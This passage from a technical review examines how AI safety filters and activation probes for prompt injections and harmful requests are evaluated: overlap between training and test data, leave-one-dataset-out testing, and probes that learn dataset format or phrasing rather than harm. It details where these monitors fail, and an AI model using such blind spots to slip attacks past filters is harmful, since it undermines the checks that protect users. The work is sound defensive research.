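Retraining without the overlapping examples is a better test. StepGuard's training data described some tools in much the same way as the benchmarks did. StepGuard compares a filter trained on all 3,000 examples with one trained on the 2,814 left after removing those whose tool descriptions had a similarity above 0.90 with a benchmark tool. Average accuracy over four benchmarks was 79.2% with the full data and 80.9% with the filtered data. Accuracy fell by 2.4 points on one benchmark and rose by about 3 points on each of the others. With only one training run per version, differences of that size could be due to chance, but the shared tool descriptions are unlikely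 to have raised accuracy much.

Exact copies of test items have a more predictable effect. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) trained models to find security flaws in code, adding between 20% and 100% of the test set to the training data. F1 rose almost linearly with the share added, as the weighted-average formula would predict.

### Grouping linked items before the split

Developers who control both sets can keep duplicates by using a grouped split. They link every pair that any of the methods flags, then place each group of connected items entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set. If A resembles B and B resembles C, all three stay together, even if A and C look different.

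Knowing how people made the data can also reveal links. Fomin merged the 114 Gandalf prompts into Mosscap, another Lakera dataset, because both contain attempts to get a secret password from a chatbot and Fomin had given them the same system prompt. A text search might not have linked the attackers' messages.

Groups of linked prompts can grow until no split is possible. A loose similarity threshold can cause this by linking unrelated items through a chain of weak matches. Linking prompts that share a template or a request can also cause it. In the dataset from the last section, which has 50 requests in each of 20 templates, this connects all 1,000 prompts. The developer can instead reserve 4 templates and 10 requests for testing. The 40 prompts that combine a reserved template with a reserved request form the test set, and the 640 that use neither form the training set. The other 320 mix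 reserved and unreserved parts, so the developer has to leave them out of both sets.

### What developers disclose

These methods are of little use to an outside evaluator without access to the training data. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues argue that developers who report results on public test sets should publish their training data, report how much it overlaps with those sets, or do both. They compare this to publishing confidence intervals and leave the choice of method to the developer.

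Zhang, Klyman and colleagues checked the main language models of 30 developers, using information from before September 2024. They found that four developers had released their training data and five others had published an analysis of its overlap with test data. They also proposed a shared protocol to make overlap figures comparable. Writer, Meta and Cohere showed interest, but few others adopted it, which the researchers attribute to a lack of incentives.

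Disclosure is at least as patchy for safety filters. Liu could audit the training data of only two of fifteen injection filters, one of the five released in 2025 and one of the four from 2026. PIGuard's developers published their training examples, and Horizon-Labs published the program that assembles its training set from public sources. Most of the other developers named their sources at best. Liu searched the five Horizon-Labs sources that contain injections in documents or tool outputs and found no attacks from BIPIA or InjecAgent and none of AgentDojo's templates. Copied attacks are therefore unlikely to explain why Horizon-Labs had the best detection rate on both agent benchmarks, 82.2% on AgentDojo and 100% on τ-bench. However, Liu searched only for exact text and could have missed paraphrases.

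Several filter developers published their own audits in 2026, with very different levels of detail:

- *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026), which introduces an agent filter called Tri-Guard, reports overlap for sequences of 1 to 13 words. It falls to 0% at 10 words. This is good evidence against long copied passages but says nothing about paraphrases.
- *GuardNet* (2026) declares "partial leakage" in one test set and adds results on JailbreakBench's prompts, where the filter's AUC is 0.747.
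- *StepGuard* reports full similarity statistics for each benchmark, along with the retraining experiment.
- Oblakov and colleagues report overlap for each benchmark, the limits of their scan and the effect of removing matches. They have not released the training data, so nobody else can repeat the audit with a method that detects paraphrases or translations.

A thorough audit of one filter doesn't make a comparison fair if the other filters' training data goes unchecked. Oblakov and colleagues compared their model with 34 other filters but could rescan only their own training data, so they can't tell how the ranking would change if every developer removed the overlap. They did note that one competitor, an Nvidia guard model, was trained partly on data derived from Aegis-2.0, the benchmark on which it had the highest prompt score.

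## Testing on whole datasets left out of training

Even after duplicates are deleted, training and test prompts from the same dataset may share a format, a typical length or the habits of the people who wrote them. Leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) evaluation addresses this by training on every dataset but one, testing on the one left out, and repeating this until each dataset has been the test set.

Testing on datasets left out of training is older than guard models. It resembles the cross-dataset tests of hate speech classifiers that Yin and Zubiaga reviewed. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), by Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz, applied the idea to styles of picture. A standard image classifier trained on three styles and tested on the fourth was right on 97.8% of photographs but only 77.9% of cartoons. Fomin, who credits this paper with the method, applied it to filters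 for malicious prompts.

### One fold worked through

For a collection of *K* datasets, LODO has four steps:

1. Set aside one dataset, *D*_i, including both its attacks and its harmless prompts.
2. Train a new classifier on the other *K* − 1 datasets. Every choice that depends on data, such as the threshold, should use only these datasets.
3. Score every prompt in *D*_i.
4. Put *D*_i back, set aside the next dataset and start again.

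Fomin's collection has 105,034 prompts from 18 datasets, or 17 after two closely related ones are merged. In the HarmBench fold, the probe trains on the 104,634 prompts that remain after removing that dataset's 400 requests. For each training prompt, the language model Llama-3.1-8B produces a vector of 4,096 numbers at the end of the user's message, and the probe learns one weight per number. The probe then scores the 400 withheld requests and flags 171 of them, or 42.8%. The next fold puts HarmBench back into the training data and withholds AdvBench. The new probe flags 472 of AdvBench's 520 requests, or 90.8%.

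The full procedure produces 17 probes, each with its own score. A developer would deploy none of these probes, because the final version would be trained on all the data. LODO scores therefore estimate how a filter built the same way would handle a new dataset.

### Fomin's results

Fomin repeated the comparison with probes on four language models.

| Language model | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, LODO |
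|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

The four probes look equally good under cross-validation, but they lose between 8 and 17 points of AUC under leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) testing, and the two on the smallest models lose the most. The Llama probe's AUC falls from 0.996 to 0.912, which means that it puts 8.8% of attack-harmless pairs in the wrong order instead of 0.4%.

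A larger model doesn't solve the problem. In a partial run on Llama-3.3-70B, the LODO AUC was 0.910. At the layer with the best overall accuracy, the probe on the 70B model detected only 28.7% of InjecAgent's attacks, compared with 98.9% for the probe on the 8B model.

Six of the datasets have official test splits, so Fomin could compare accuracy on each test split with and without the rest of that dataset in the training data. The figures are for Llama-3.1-8B.

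| Dataset | Same dataset in training | Dataset withheld | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav (jailbreaks, injections and harmless prompts) | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| Mosscap (attempts to get a password) | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| Qualifire (jailbreaks and harmless prompts) | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| Enron (harmless emails) | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| Deepset (injections and harmless prompts) | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
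| SafeGuard (injections and harmless prompts) | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

The gap can be small because a dataset's prompts are easy for the probe whether or not it has trained on that dataset, as with SafeGuard, or because they are hard either way, as with Deepset. The fall on Enron consists entirely of false alarms. The share of office emails that the probe wrongly flags rises from 0.8% to 17.4% when it has not trained on that collection.

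David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), in *Latent Undertow*, repeated the test with 29 datasets and 168,440 prompts. They compared five probe designs, including three that read the whole user message instead of only its end. AUC fell from 0.998 to between 0.81 and 0.92, depending on the design. Fomin worked on both studies and both used Llama-3.1-8B, so this is not an independent replication. But it shows that the gap isn't limited to the original 18 datasets or to probes that read a single token.

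### Withholding a whole category

When HarmBench is left out of training, AdvBench stays in, and the two datasets have a common origin. To remove the help that related datasets give, Fomin also ran a leave-one-category-out test, which withholds all the datasets in a category together.

| Category withheld | Accuracy, one dataset withheld | Accuracy, whole category withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests (AdvBench, HarmBench) | 71.1% | 44.6% |
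| Jailbreaks (WildJailbreak, Yanismiraoui) | 70.8% | 69.8% |
| Indirect injections (BIPIA, InjecAgent, LLMail) | 62.3% | 61.6% |
| Harmless text (five datasets) | 94.2% | 90.5% |

Detection of harmful requests falls by 26.5 points, which Fomin attributes to how closely the two datasets cluster in the model's activations. The 71.1% is slightly higher than the 69.9% calculated from the separate AdvBench and HarmBench scores, so it may come from a slightly different run, but the fall is at least 25 points either way.

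Training on HarmBench helped the probe detect AdvBench much more than the reverse. With HarmBench in the training data, the probe caught 90.8% of AdvBench. With AdvBench in the training data, it caught only 42.8% of HarmBench. If HarmBench detection stayed at 42.8% when both datasets were left out of training, AdvBench detection must have fallen to about 46%. Fomin doesn't give the two figures separately, but even if the probe had missed all of HarmBench, it could have caught no more than 79% of AdvBench. The 90.8% in the ordinary LODO test therefore depended substantially on having a related dataset in the training data.

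Training on AdvBench helped less with HarmBench, probably because half of HarmBench's requests are copyright or contextual ones, which AdvBench mostly lacks. Nearly all of the 171 requests that the probe caught could be from the other half.

The one-point fall for jailbreaks is weaker evidence of robustness than it looks. Fomin withheld two jailbreak datasets, but Jayavibhav and Qualifire also contain jailbreaks and remained in training because Fomin classed them as mixed. The test therefore did not measure how the probe handles jailbreaks when its training data contains none.

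The 0.7-point drop in accuracy on indirect injections combines larger changes in opposite directions. LLMail's score rose by 9.9 points, so accuracy on BIPIA and InjecAgent combined must have dropped by about 7 points.

### How firm the figures are

Fomin's two accuracy columns for the six datasets come from different prompts. The first uses each dataset's official test portion, and the second uses the prompts in Fomin's collection. For Mosscap, one column covers 27,728 prompts and the other 10,114. If one set is harder, part of the gap is unrelated to training. Deepset's 2.5-point gap could easily be due to chance, because its test portion is so small.

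The fixed threshold of 0.5 matters more because it mixes two kinds of failure. A probe may rank a new dataset's attacks below its harmless prompts, or it may rank them well but score them too low to reach the threshold. An operator can fix the second problem, called miscalibration, by moving the threshold. Fomin found that the best threshold, judged by F1, ranged from 0.01 on BIPIA and Deepset to 0.73 on Jayavibhav. Using 0.5 instead of the best value lowered F1 by 17 points on BIPIA and 8 on Deepset, but by less than one on Jayavibhav. Jayavibhav's gap, the largest in the table, is therefore mainly a ranking failure. Both problems occur on BIPIA, where the probe's AUC was only 0.655.

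These best thresholds are chosen using the test data's labels, which an operator would not have for a new source of text. Miscalibration is therefore a real failure in deployment, though a modest number of labelled examples might fix it. Some evaluators now measure it directly. *Gate AI* (Goehausen and Sousa, 2026), an evaluation of a commercial filter, finds the threshold each dataset needs to reach the same false-positive rate and checks how widely those thresholds vary.

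AUC doesn't depend on the threshold, but it needs both attacks and harmless prompts, and 11 of Fomin's 17 datasets contain only one or the other. Fomin therefore pooled the scores from all 17 folds and calculated one AUC. The pooled figure compares attacks scored by one probe with harmless prompts scored by another, and the two probes may not use the same scale. *Tournament Leave-pair-out Cross-validation for Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Analysis* (2018) warns that pooling can push AUC well below its true value.

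*Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (2024) gives an extreme example. Each example in a half-positive, half-negative dataset is withheld in turn, and a dummy model ignores the input and predicts the average label of the remaining examples. Withholding a positive example lowers that average, so every positive gets a lower score than every negative. The pooled AUC is 0, compared with the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

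LODO can skew the balance of the training data in the same way. Attacks make up 47% of Fomin's collection, but 41% without Mosscap, which is all attacks, and 52% without Dolly, which is all harmless. A dummy model that always predicts the share of attacks in its training data would therefore rank every Dolly instruction as more suspicious than every Mosscap attack. Fomin's training method gives the two classes equal total weight, which should remove this bias, although the probes' scales may differ for other reasons. Any remaining bias probably lowers the LODO score and exaggerates the gap.

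To avoid the pooled AUC, Fomin also checked accuracy using only datasets that contain both classes. Across five such datasets, accuracy was on average 12.5 points lower under LODO than under cross-validation, with gaps from 3.4 to 22.2 points. The fall is therefore not just an artefact of single-class datasets. Fomin left BIPIA out of this check because 95% of its examples are attacks, and reports an average gap of 41.1 points with it included.

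The average gap of 41.1 points can't describe the same probe as the main results. BIPIA supplies 15,000 of the 40,992 prompts in the six datasets, so an average of 41.1 would require a gap of about 91 points on BIPIA. But the main probe was right on 63.1% of BIPIA when it was withheld, so its gap there is at most 36.9 points, and the average for all six can't exceed about 21. The larger figure may come from a probe at a different layer of the language model, since accuracy on BIPIA was below 8% at two earlier layers.

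Scores for individual datasets are sensitive to which token the probe reads. Moving the probe four tokens later, from the last token of the user's message to the last token of the whole prompt, raised detection on HarmBench from 42.8% to 65.0% and lowered it on LLMail from 71.4% to 29.1%. The average over all the data changed by only 2.9 points. A developer could therefore get a very different HarmBench score from the same language model and training data.

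Fomin's 95% confidence interval for the Llama probe's LODO AUC, 0.911 to 0.915, is also too narrow for most readers' purposes, because it treats the 105,034 prompts as independent. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) explains that pooled scores estimate performance on a random new observation, while averages over groups estimate performance on a random new group. For estimating how a filter will do on a new dataset, there are only 17 observations, one per dataset. The probe's average accuracy over the 17 datasets was 80.6%, with a standard deviation of 16 points, so the margin of error for that average is about plus or minus 8 points. Accuracy on any one new dataset could differ from the average by much more.

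None of this eliminates the fall, which occurred with all four language models, with all five probe designs in the second study, and in the check that used neither a pooled AUC nor single-class datasets. Its size is much less certain, and 8.4 points of AUC is best read as one estimate for one collection.

### Withholding an attack source and a harmless source together

A LODO test can still be too easy if only the attacks are new. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) tests a filter called AdvGuard by withholding one of four attack families from training at a time. AdvGuard caught an average of 99.98% of the attacks in the withheld family, including every attack in three of the four, and raised no false alarms. But the harmless prompts came from a random split of one pool, so AdvGuard was trained and tested on the same kind of harmless text. A filter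 that had learned to recognise that pool and flag everything else would get the same score.

In the ESLD paper, Narendra closed this loophole by withholding one attack dataset and one harmless dataset from training at the same time. The test for direct attacks pairs six attack datasets with four harmless ones, for 24 pairs. The test for indirect injections pairs four attack datasets with the same four harmless ones, for 16 pairs. For each pair, Narendra trained a probe on 1,500 attacks and 1,500 harmless prompts from the remaining datasets, repeated this with five random samples, and averaged the results. Every test pair contains both classes, so Narendra could calculate an AUC from a single probe's scores without pooling across probes.

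Choosing the probe's layer can cause a subtler form of leakage. A language model has dozens of layers, and an evaluator who tries them all and reports the best test score has used the test set for model selection. Fomin chose layers by their LODO accuracy for three of the four models, so those models' LODO scores are probably a little too high. For Llama-3.1-8B, Fomin used the final layer by default, even though an earlier one did slightly better.

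Narendra instead ran a second LODO test inside each training set. Setting aside one direct-attack dataset and one harmless dataset leaves five direct-attack and three harmless datasets, which form 15 inner pairs for comparing layers. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) does much the same with six benchmarks of agent behaviour, choosing each probe's settings by withholding each of the five training benchmarks in turn.

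Narendra's final step relaxes the rule slightly. Because a deployed filter has to use one layer for everything, Narendra averaged the inner scores over all the outer pairs and picked a single layer per guard model and attack type. A dataset withheld in one outer pair is in the training data of others, so every dataset had some influence on the choice. The effect must be small, because the alternative layers Narendra reports changed balanced accuracy by at most 1.3 points.

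The probes read the activations of four guard models, with these results:

| Guard model | Direct attacks, balanced accuracy | Direct attacks, AUC | Indirect injections, balanced accuracy | Indirect injections, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| WildGuard-7B | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.98 |

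After training on only 3,000 prompts, the probes reached an AUC of 0.88 on attacks and harmless text from unfamiliar datasets, far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Near-copies are unlikely to explain this result, because Narendra excluded AdvBench and HarmBench for overlapping with other datasets. Some of what the probes learn therefore carries over to new datasets, but Narendra doesn't report how the same probes score on a random split, so we don't know how much accuracy they lose.

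The probe also had a higher balanced accuracy than the guard model's own verdict in seven of the eight cases, and its average advantage across all eight was 16.4 points. The exception was WildGuard on direct attacks, which its developers had trained it to detect. The comparison on indirect injections favors the probes, because they were trained on indirect injections and the guard models mostly weren't.

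The scores for indirect injections are higher than those for direct attacks but warrant more caution. The injections appear inside emails, tables, code and tool outputs, while the harmless datasets are three collections of ordinary instructions and questions plus the Enron emails. A probe could therefore separate most of the two classes by detecting whether the text looks like a document or tool output. Because no harmless dataset contains clean tool outputs, this would work on every withheld pair, though less well on those with Enron. On direct attacks, which are mostly plain requests like the harmless prompts, the AUC is 0.88 to 0.93. Testing the same probes on clean tool outputs would show how much of the difference in scores comes from format.

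### Splitting by clusters when the sources are unknown

LODO requires a record of which dataset each prompt came from. When someone has merged several collections and lost that record, an evaluator can group similar texts and withhold whole groups from training.

Züfle, Dankers and Titov (2023), in *Latent Feature-based Data Splits to Improve Generalisation Evaluation*, developed a way to do this for hate speech. They fine-tuned a language model on the task, took its internal vector for each post, and used *k*-means, a standard method for grouping nearby points, to divide the posts into 3 to 50 clusters. Their harder version, Closest-Split, starts with the cluster farthest from all the others and adds its nearest neighbours until the test set holds 10% of the data. The training and test sets have the same class proportions, so a change in the class mix can't explain a fall in score.

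On 22,317 Reddit comments, the F1 scores of four models fell from about 82% on random splits to mostly between 0 and 25% on Closest-Split. On a second dataset, of posts from Twitter and Gab, scores fell by around 36 points, to the level of random guessing or below.

Züfle and colleagues ruled out the explanation that removing a whole region of the data left too little to learn from. They tested the same models on posts they had set aside at the start, and models trained on the Closest-Split data did about as well as those trained on a random sample. The split was also hard for models other than the one used to create it, so an evaluator could build it once and use it to compare several filters.

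These scores are closer to a worst case than to a forecast. The clusters are built from the vectors of a model already fine-tuned on the labels. In the examples that Züfle and colleagues plotted, the test cluster sits between the hateful and harmless regions, where the hardest posts are. Clusters from a model without this fine-tuning weren't as hard. Züfle and colleagues say that their splits probably underestimate performance in practice, and they recommend the splits for research.

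The clusters also don't correspond to any easily named property of the text. On the Twitter and Gab data, performance fell more when the training and test sets shared fewer words (a correlation of −0.51), but the Reddit data showed no such relationship. For a safety filter, clusters may be a reasonable substitute for source labels that have been lost. In Fomin's collection, prompts from the same dataset had an average similarity of 0.751 in the language model's activations, compared with 0.662 for prompts from different datasets. But a cluster could equally well be a topic or language that spans several sources, and withholding it would then not test how the filter handles an unseen source.

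### Limits of LODO

The most obvious limit of LODO is compute, because it needs one training run per dataset. That takes minutes for a simple probe but could be prohibitive for a guard model with billions of parameters. Narendra's nested version needs even more runs. For direct attacks, it requires 360 inner probes for each layer and random sample, which is practical only because fitting a probe to stored activations takes seconds. Even with probes, Fomin had to cut LLMail from 9,998 prompts to 299 in the run on Llama-3.3-70B. A single split that trains on some sources and tests on the rest, like the one Majhi and colleagues used, takes much less compute but gives less information about which sources cause trouble.

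Only someone who can retrain the filter can use LODO, so outside evaluators have to look for benchmarks that its developers didn't use.

A low LODO score can also mean that a dataset is hard for any filter. Goehausen and Sousa run LODO on every release of their filter and report that one dataset, ilion-bench, scores far below the average, which they attribute to its unusual role-playing structure. But in ordinary cross-validation, with most of ilion-bench in training, the filter's F1 on it was still only 74.6%, against an average of 95.7% across datasets. Much of the shortfall therefore existed before they withheld the dataset. Comparing each LODO score with a cross-validation score on the same prompts separates a dataset's difficulty from the effect of withholding it.

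The choice of datasets matters just as much. Liu did not use LODO, but ranked fifteen released injection filters on several benchmarks and compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Tau was 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo, so a filter's rank on one did not help predict its rank on the other. Even between AgentDojo and τ-bench, which both test agent tasks, tau was only 0.28. Rankings by false-positive rate were more consistent, with a tau of 0.67 between the two agent benchmarks. A developer who picks a filter design by its average LODO score may pick a different one after adding or removing a few datasets.

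Finally, LODO treats each dataset as independent of the rest. Fomin points out that when datasets share construction methods, the test understates how much performance a filter will lose in deployment. The AdvBench result is a measured example of this problem, which withholding related datasets together corrects. Grouping doesn't help when every dataset shares a feature, such as attacks that are always longer than the harmless prompts, because the feature remains in the training data whichever datasets are withheld. LODO also doesn't remove test prompts from the language model's pretraining data, which almost certainly includes popular injection datasets, according to Goehausen and Sousa.

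## How filters learn to recognise the dataset instead of the attack

When a dataset contains only attacks or only harmless text, any feature that identifies the dataset, such as length, layout or tone, also predicts the label. A filter can then score well by recognising which dataset each prompt came from. Deleting duplicates does not remove these features.

### Emails as the only harmless text

Suppose a developer has 1,000 harmless texts, all office emails, and 1,000 attacks, all typed into a chatbot. Every email has a subject line and no attack does, so the rule "anything with a subject line is harmless" classifies all 2,000 texts correctly. The rule keeps its perfect score on a random split, under cross-validation and after the removal of every near-duplicate, because even emails with very different content have subject lines.

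On a test set of 100 attacks hidden in emails and 100 ordinary chatbot questions, the rule passes every attack and flags every question, so its accuracy is zero. A trained filter combines many signs instead of using one rule, but training reinforces any sign that separates the two classes. If subject lines separate them as well as real signs of an attack do, training doesn't favour the real signs.

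Fomin's pool is less extreme, but 11 of its 17 datasets, containing 61% of the prompts, have only one label. A classifier could ignore the text of the prompts and just look up the share of attacks in each prompt's dataset. Going by the published dataset sizes, choosing each dataset's more common label would be right for about 90% of the prompts. Using the share as a score would give an AUC of 0.97, not far below the probe's 0.996 in cross-validation. For a withheld dataset, the classifier would have no share to look up and could only guess.

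The Enron emails are the closest match to the toy example, and the probe's false alarms on them rose sharply when they were left out of its training data. Without Enron, most emails in the training pool come from LLMail and BIPIA, where nearly every prompt is an attack, so the probe may even learn to treat an email layout as a sign of an attack.

### Looking for shortcuts inside a probe

To check whether activations reveal a prompt's source, Fomin trained a second classifier to identify the dataset each prompt came from. It was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for random guessing among the 18 datasets (counting Gandalf and Mosscap separately). Its input was the output of a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts an activation vector into a much longer list of numbers, almost all of them zero. Ideally each number, called a feature, corresponds to one recognisable concept. Accuracy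 on raw activations was 89.1%.

That doesn't prove that the safety probe relies on a prompt's source. Any representation good enough to tell a request for illegal firearms from an office email will also tell AdvBench from Enron. Fomin's retention score looks at the probe's own weights instead. Let *w*_j be the weight of feature *j* when the probe trains on everything, and *w*_j(−i) its weight when dataset *i* is left out. The score is

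*r*_j = the smallest value, over all datasets *i*, of *w*_j(−i) / *w*_j

Suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0 in the full probe, 1.9 without Enron, 0.3 without Mosscap, and close to 2.0 when any other dataset is left out. Its retention score is 0.3 / 2.0, or 0.15. A score near 1 means the weight doesn't depend on any single dataset, and a negative score means leaving one out reverses the feature's effect. Fomin calls a feature a shortcut if it scores below 0.5.

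Of the 50 features with the largest weights in the Llama-3.1-8B probe, 14 (28%) were shortcuts. On Gemma-3-27B it was 22 of 50 (44%). Fomin divides the 14 into two kinds:

- Eight are pure dataset shortcuts. They are active about as often on harmless text as on attacks, and get their weight from marking a particular dataset, as email formatting marks Enron.
- Six are context-dependent shortcuts. They are active at least 1.5 times as often on attacks, so they look like real signs of an attack, but their weight still depends on one dataset. One of them kept only 3% of its weight when Jayavibhav was absent.

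These counts depend heavily on the cut-offs. Setting the retention limit at 0.3 or 0.7 instead of 0.5 changes the Llama figure to 14% or 56%. Requiring features to be active twice as often on attacks, instead of 1.5 times, leaves only one context-dependent shortcut.

A good feature can also have a low retention score. Mosscap supplied six of the 14 shortcuts, but it also supplies most of the pool's attempts to extract a password. A feature that detects such attempts would lose much of its weight without Mosscap, even though it detects a real attack. A feature that detects the system prompt Fomin attached to every Mosscap message would also lose its weight, but it would be a shortcut. Both would score low, so 28% and 44% are better read as the share of features that depend on one dataset than as the share that are spurious.

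### Seven attempts to close the gap

If signs of the dataset and signs of harm were separate, removing the signs of the dataset should leave the signs of harm intact. Fomin tested this by finding the 16 directions in the activations that best distinguish the datasets, removing them and retraining the probe. LODO accuracy fell by 1.75 points, whereas removing 16 random directions changed it by only 0.02 points on average over ten repeats. Removing the dataset directions had much larger effects on individual datasets, raising accuracy on LLMail by 21.4 points and lowering it on InjecAgent by 34.4.

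The probe's weights also overlap with the removed directions. About 9.2% of their length lies within those 16 directions, compared with the 0.4% expected by chance (16 of 4,096 dimensions). Fomin concludes that the dataset signal and the safety signal partly overlap. But some overlap was unavoidable because AdvBench is all attacks and Dolly is all harmless, so directions that separate the two must carry some information about harm.

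Fomin also tried six other methods, most of them standard ways to make a classifier less dependent on its sources.

| Method | Change in LODO accuracy, points |
|---|---|
| Training against an opponent that tries to name the dataset | +0.4 |
| Removing the 16 dataset directions | −1.75 |
| Weighting prompts by 1 / dataset size | −1.0 |
| Weighting prompts by 1 / square root of dataset size | −0.5 |
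| Giving attack categories equal weight | −0.8 |
| Balancing attacks and harmless text | 0.0 within datasets, −0.1 overall |
| Setting the 22 shortcut features to zero (Gemma only) | +0.7 |

None of these methods comes close to closing the gap between cross-validation and LODO. Fomin did not tune them exhaustively, and the adversarial method in the first row was unstable, gaining 13 points on BIPIA and losing 9 on Mosscap. The weighting methods' failure is unsurprising. Changing Enron's weight adds no harmful emails to it, so the layout of an Enron email predicts the label as well as before.

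Fomin also tested the Llama probe without the 14 shortcuts, and its average LODO AUC on the datasets with both labels barely changed, from 0.867 to 0.866. If those features had caused the gap, removing them should have raised the score. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that they did, and suggests that other features make up for the missing ones. The probe has 131,072 features available, so it could easily use others to recognise Mosscap. Dataset identity could therefore still be a cause, even though these 14 features aren't responsible by themselves.

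### Probes trained on one harmful and one harmless dataset

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) took a more direct approach and changed the prompts. Their probes read the last token's activation in a language model's final layer. They trained each probe on one harmful dataset and one harmless one, with at most 500 prompts from each. A probe trained this way can easily learn a shortcut, because any difference between the two datasets predicts the label.

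Probes on seven language models were at least 98.8% accurate on held-out prompts from the two datasets they were trained on, but they did worse on other datasets. After training on Alpaca and BeaverTailsEval, the probes caught 12–43% of AdvBench and 11–31% of HarmBench. With ForbiddenQuestions as the harmful training set, they caught 0.4–15% of AdvBench and at most 7.5% of HarmBench. They also wrongly flagged 5–21% of Dolly's harmless prompts.

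A probe that flags only 0.4% of AdvBench has learned to classify such prompts as safe, rather than being uncertain about them. Sentence form may be part of the reason. BeaverTailsEval and ForbiddenQuestions consist largely of questions, while Alpaca consists mostly of instructions, as do AdvBench and HarmBench. A probe that had learned to associate questions with harm would pass most harmful instructions. That can't be the whole explanation, since Dolly contains many questions and the probes passed most of them. The threshold may also have been badly placed for the new data, but the paper does not report AUC, which would reveal this.

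The team also trained naive Bayes classifiers, which use only how often each word or short phrase occurs in the two classes. On held-out prompts from the training datasets, their accuracy ranged from 84% to 100% and was mostly above 95%. Vocabulary alone therefore nearly separates the datasets, but the probes don't necessarily rely on it, because two classifiers can reach the same score in different ways.

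**Harmless rewrites.** GPT-4o replaced the harmful words in four datasets and kept the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes had caught at least 98.6% of the original prompts. They still flagged 63–92% of the harmless versions. (The paper gives the reverse figure, an accuracy of 8–37%, because the correct answer is now "harmless".)

This is strong evidence that the probes respond to more than harm, but the test is harsher than it sounds because GPT-4o was told to choose replacements that look or sound like the original words, such as "lauder clothes" for "launder money". A language model might reasonably treat that as a misspelling.

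GPT-4o then reworded the harmless versions of AdvBench and HarmBench, and the share that the probes correctly classified as harmless rose from 21–37% to 83–100%. Since the meaning was supposed to stay the same, the phrasing must have caused most of the false alarms. Rewording the *harmful* originals too would show whether the probes had also learned something about harm or were detecting little besides phrasing, but that comparison is missing.

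The last test used the harmless prompts in XSTest, which contain alarming words (for example, "How can I kill a Python process?"). The probes flagged 40–80% of these prompts.

The results were similar for probes on earlier layers, for two other types of classifier and for language models without instruction training. When Wang and colleagues asked three of the language models directly whether a prompt was harmful, they correctly classified at least 96.5% of AdvBench and HarmBench and 99.8% of Alpaca and Dolly. The team concludes that the models understand harmfulness and the probes fail to use that understanding. This is plausible, but the reported test doesn't include the rewrites or XSTest, on which a judge that relied on keywords would have done badly.

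### Separating harm from wording

*Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) used much the same design but reached nearly the opposite result. It trained probes on only 100 AdvBench requests and 100 Alpaca instructions. Averaged over 12 small language models, the probes separated both HarmBench and JailbreakBench from Alpaca with an AUC of 0.96, and both from XSTest's harmless prompts with an AUC of about 0.98.

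Part of the difference may come from cleaning the data. In Llorente-Saguer's copies of the datasets, every AdvBench request ended with a full stop and almost no Alpaca instruction ended with punctuation, so a classifier that looked only at the final character had an AUC above 0.99. Llorente-Saguer removed the punctuation before training. The test was also easier, because AdvBench and Alpaca both contain mostly instructions, which made sentence form less useful as a shortcut, and because HarmBench and JailbreakBench both have ties to AdvBench. The result shows that a probe trained on two datasets can transfer well to related ones, but it is much weaker evidence about transfer to unrelated ones.

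*The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) used nearly the same method on five larger models but tested it on matched pairs. Each pair has one harmful and one harmless request, similar in form and on the same topic, such as deploying malware and analysing it during an authorised investigation. On the usual kind of test, AdvBench against XSTest, the AUC was at least 0.996. On the main set of 70 pairs, it fell to 0.70–0.86. With thresholds chosen on the training sources, the probes caught 94–100% of the harmful requests but also flagged 69–99% of the harmless ones.

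The same probes flagged at most 1.2% of XSTest, whereas Wang and colleagues had found that probes flagged 40–80%. So a low false-positive rate on XSTest doesn't guarantee that a probe can tell harmful from harmless requests on the same topic. The rate also varies between probes, probably because of their training data.

Schwarz also provides a better test of the naive Bayes argument. Word-count classifiers had an AUC of 0.98–0.99 on the usual test, almost as good as the probes. On the matched pairs, they dropped to 0.54–0.57, barely better than guessing. The probes ranked the harmful request above its partner in 83–93% of pairs, so they had learned something that word counts miss.

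Training on harmful and harmless prompts that share alarming vocabulary helps only up to a point. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on XSTest, where words like "kill" appear in both classes. On types of prompt left out of training, the probes had an AUC of 0.88–0.93, compared with 0.73 for the best text-only classifier. On OR-Bench, a separate benchmark of toxic prompts and harmless ones that sound dangerous, the probes scored 0.67–0.84 and the text classifier 0.64. The probes flagged 29–42% of OR-Bench's harmless but alarming prompts and at most 3% of ordinary instructions. Tsatsos regards this as a partial reproduction of the findings in *False Sense of Security*.

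Prompt-injection detectors have a similar problem. In *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026), a detector fitted to one style of injection recognised a different style with 96% accuracy, but it also flagged 98% of *harmless* instructions placed in the same wrapper as the attacks. Those flags are mistakes if the filter is meant to catch harm rather than any planted instruction. With the wrapper held constant, a detector could separate harmful goals from harmless ones, scoring 0.97 out of 1 on average across a range of layers. It scored 0.89 when the harmless goals also required the agent to take an outside action. So information about harm was available, but the original detector responded mainly to the presence of an instruction.

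### Training on many sources

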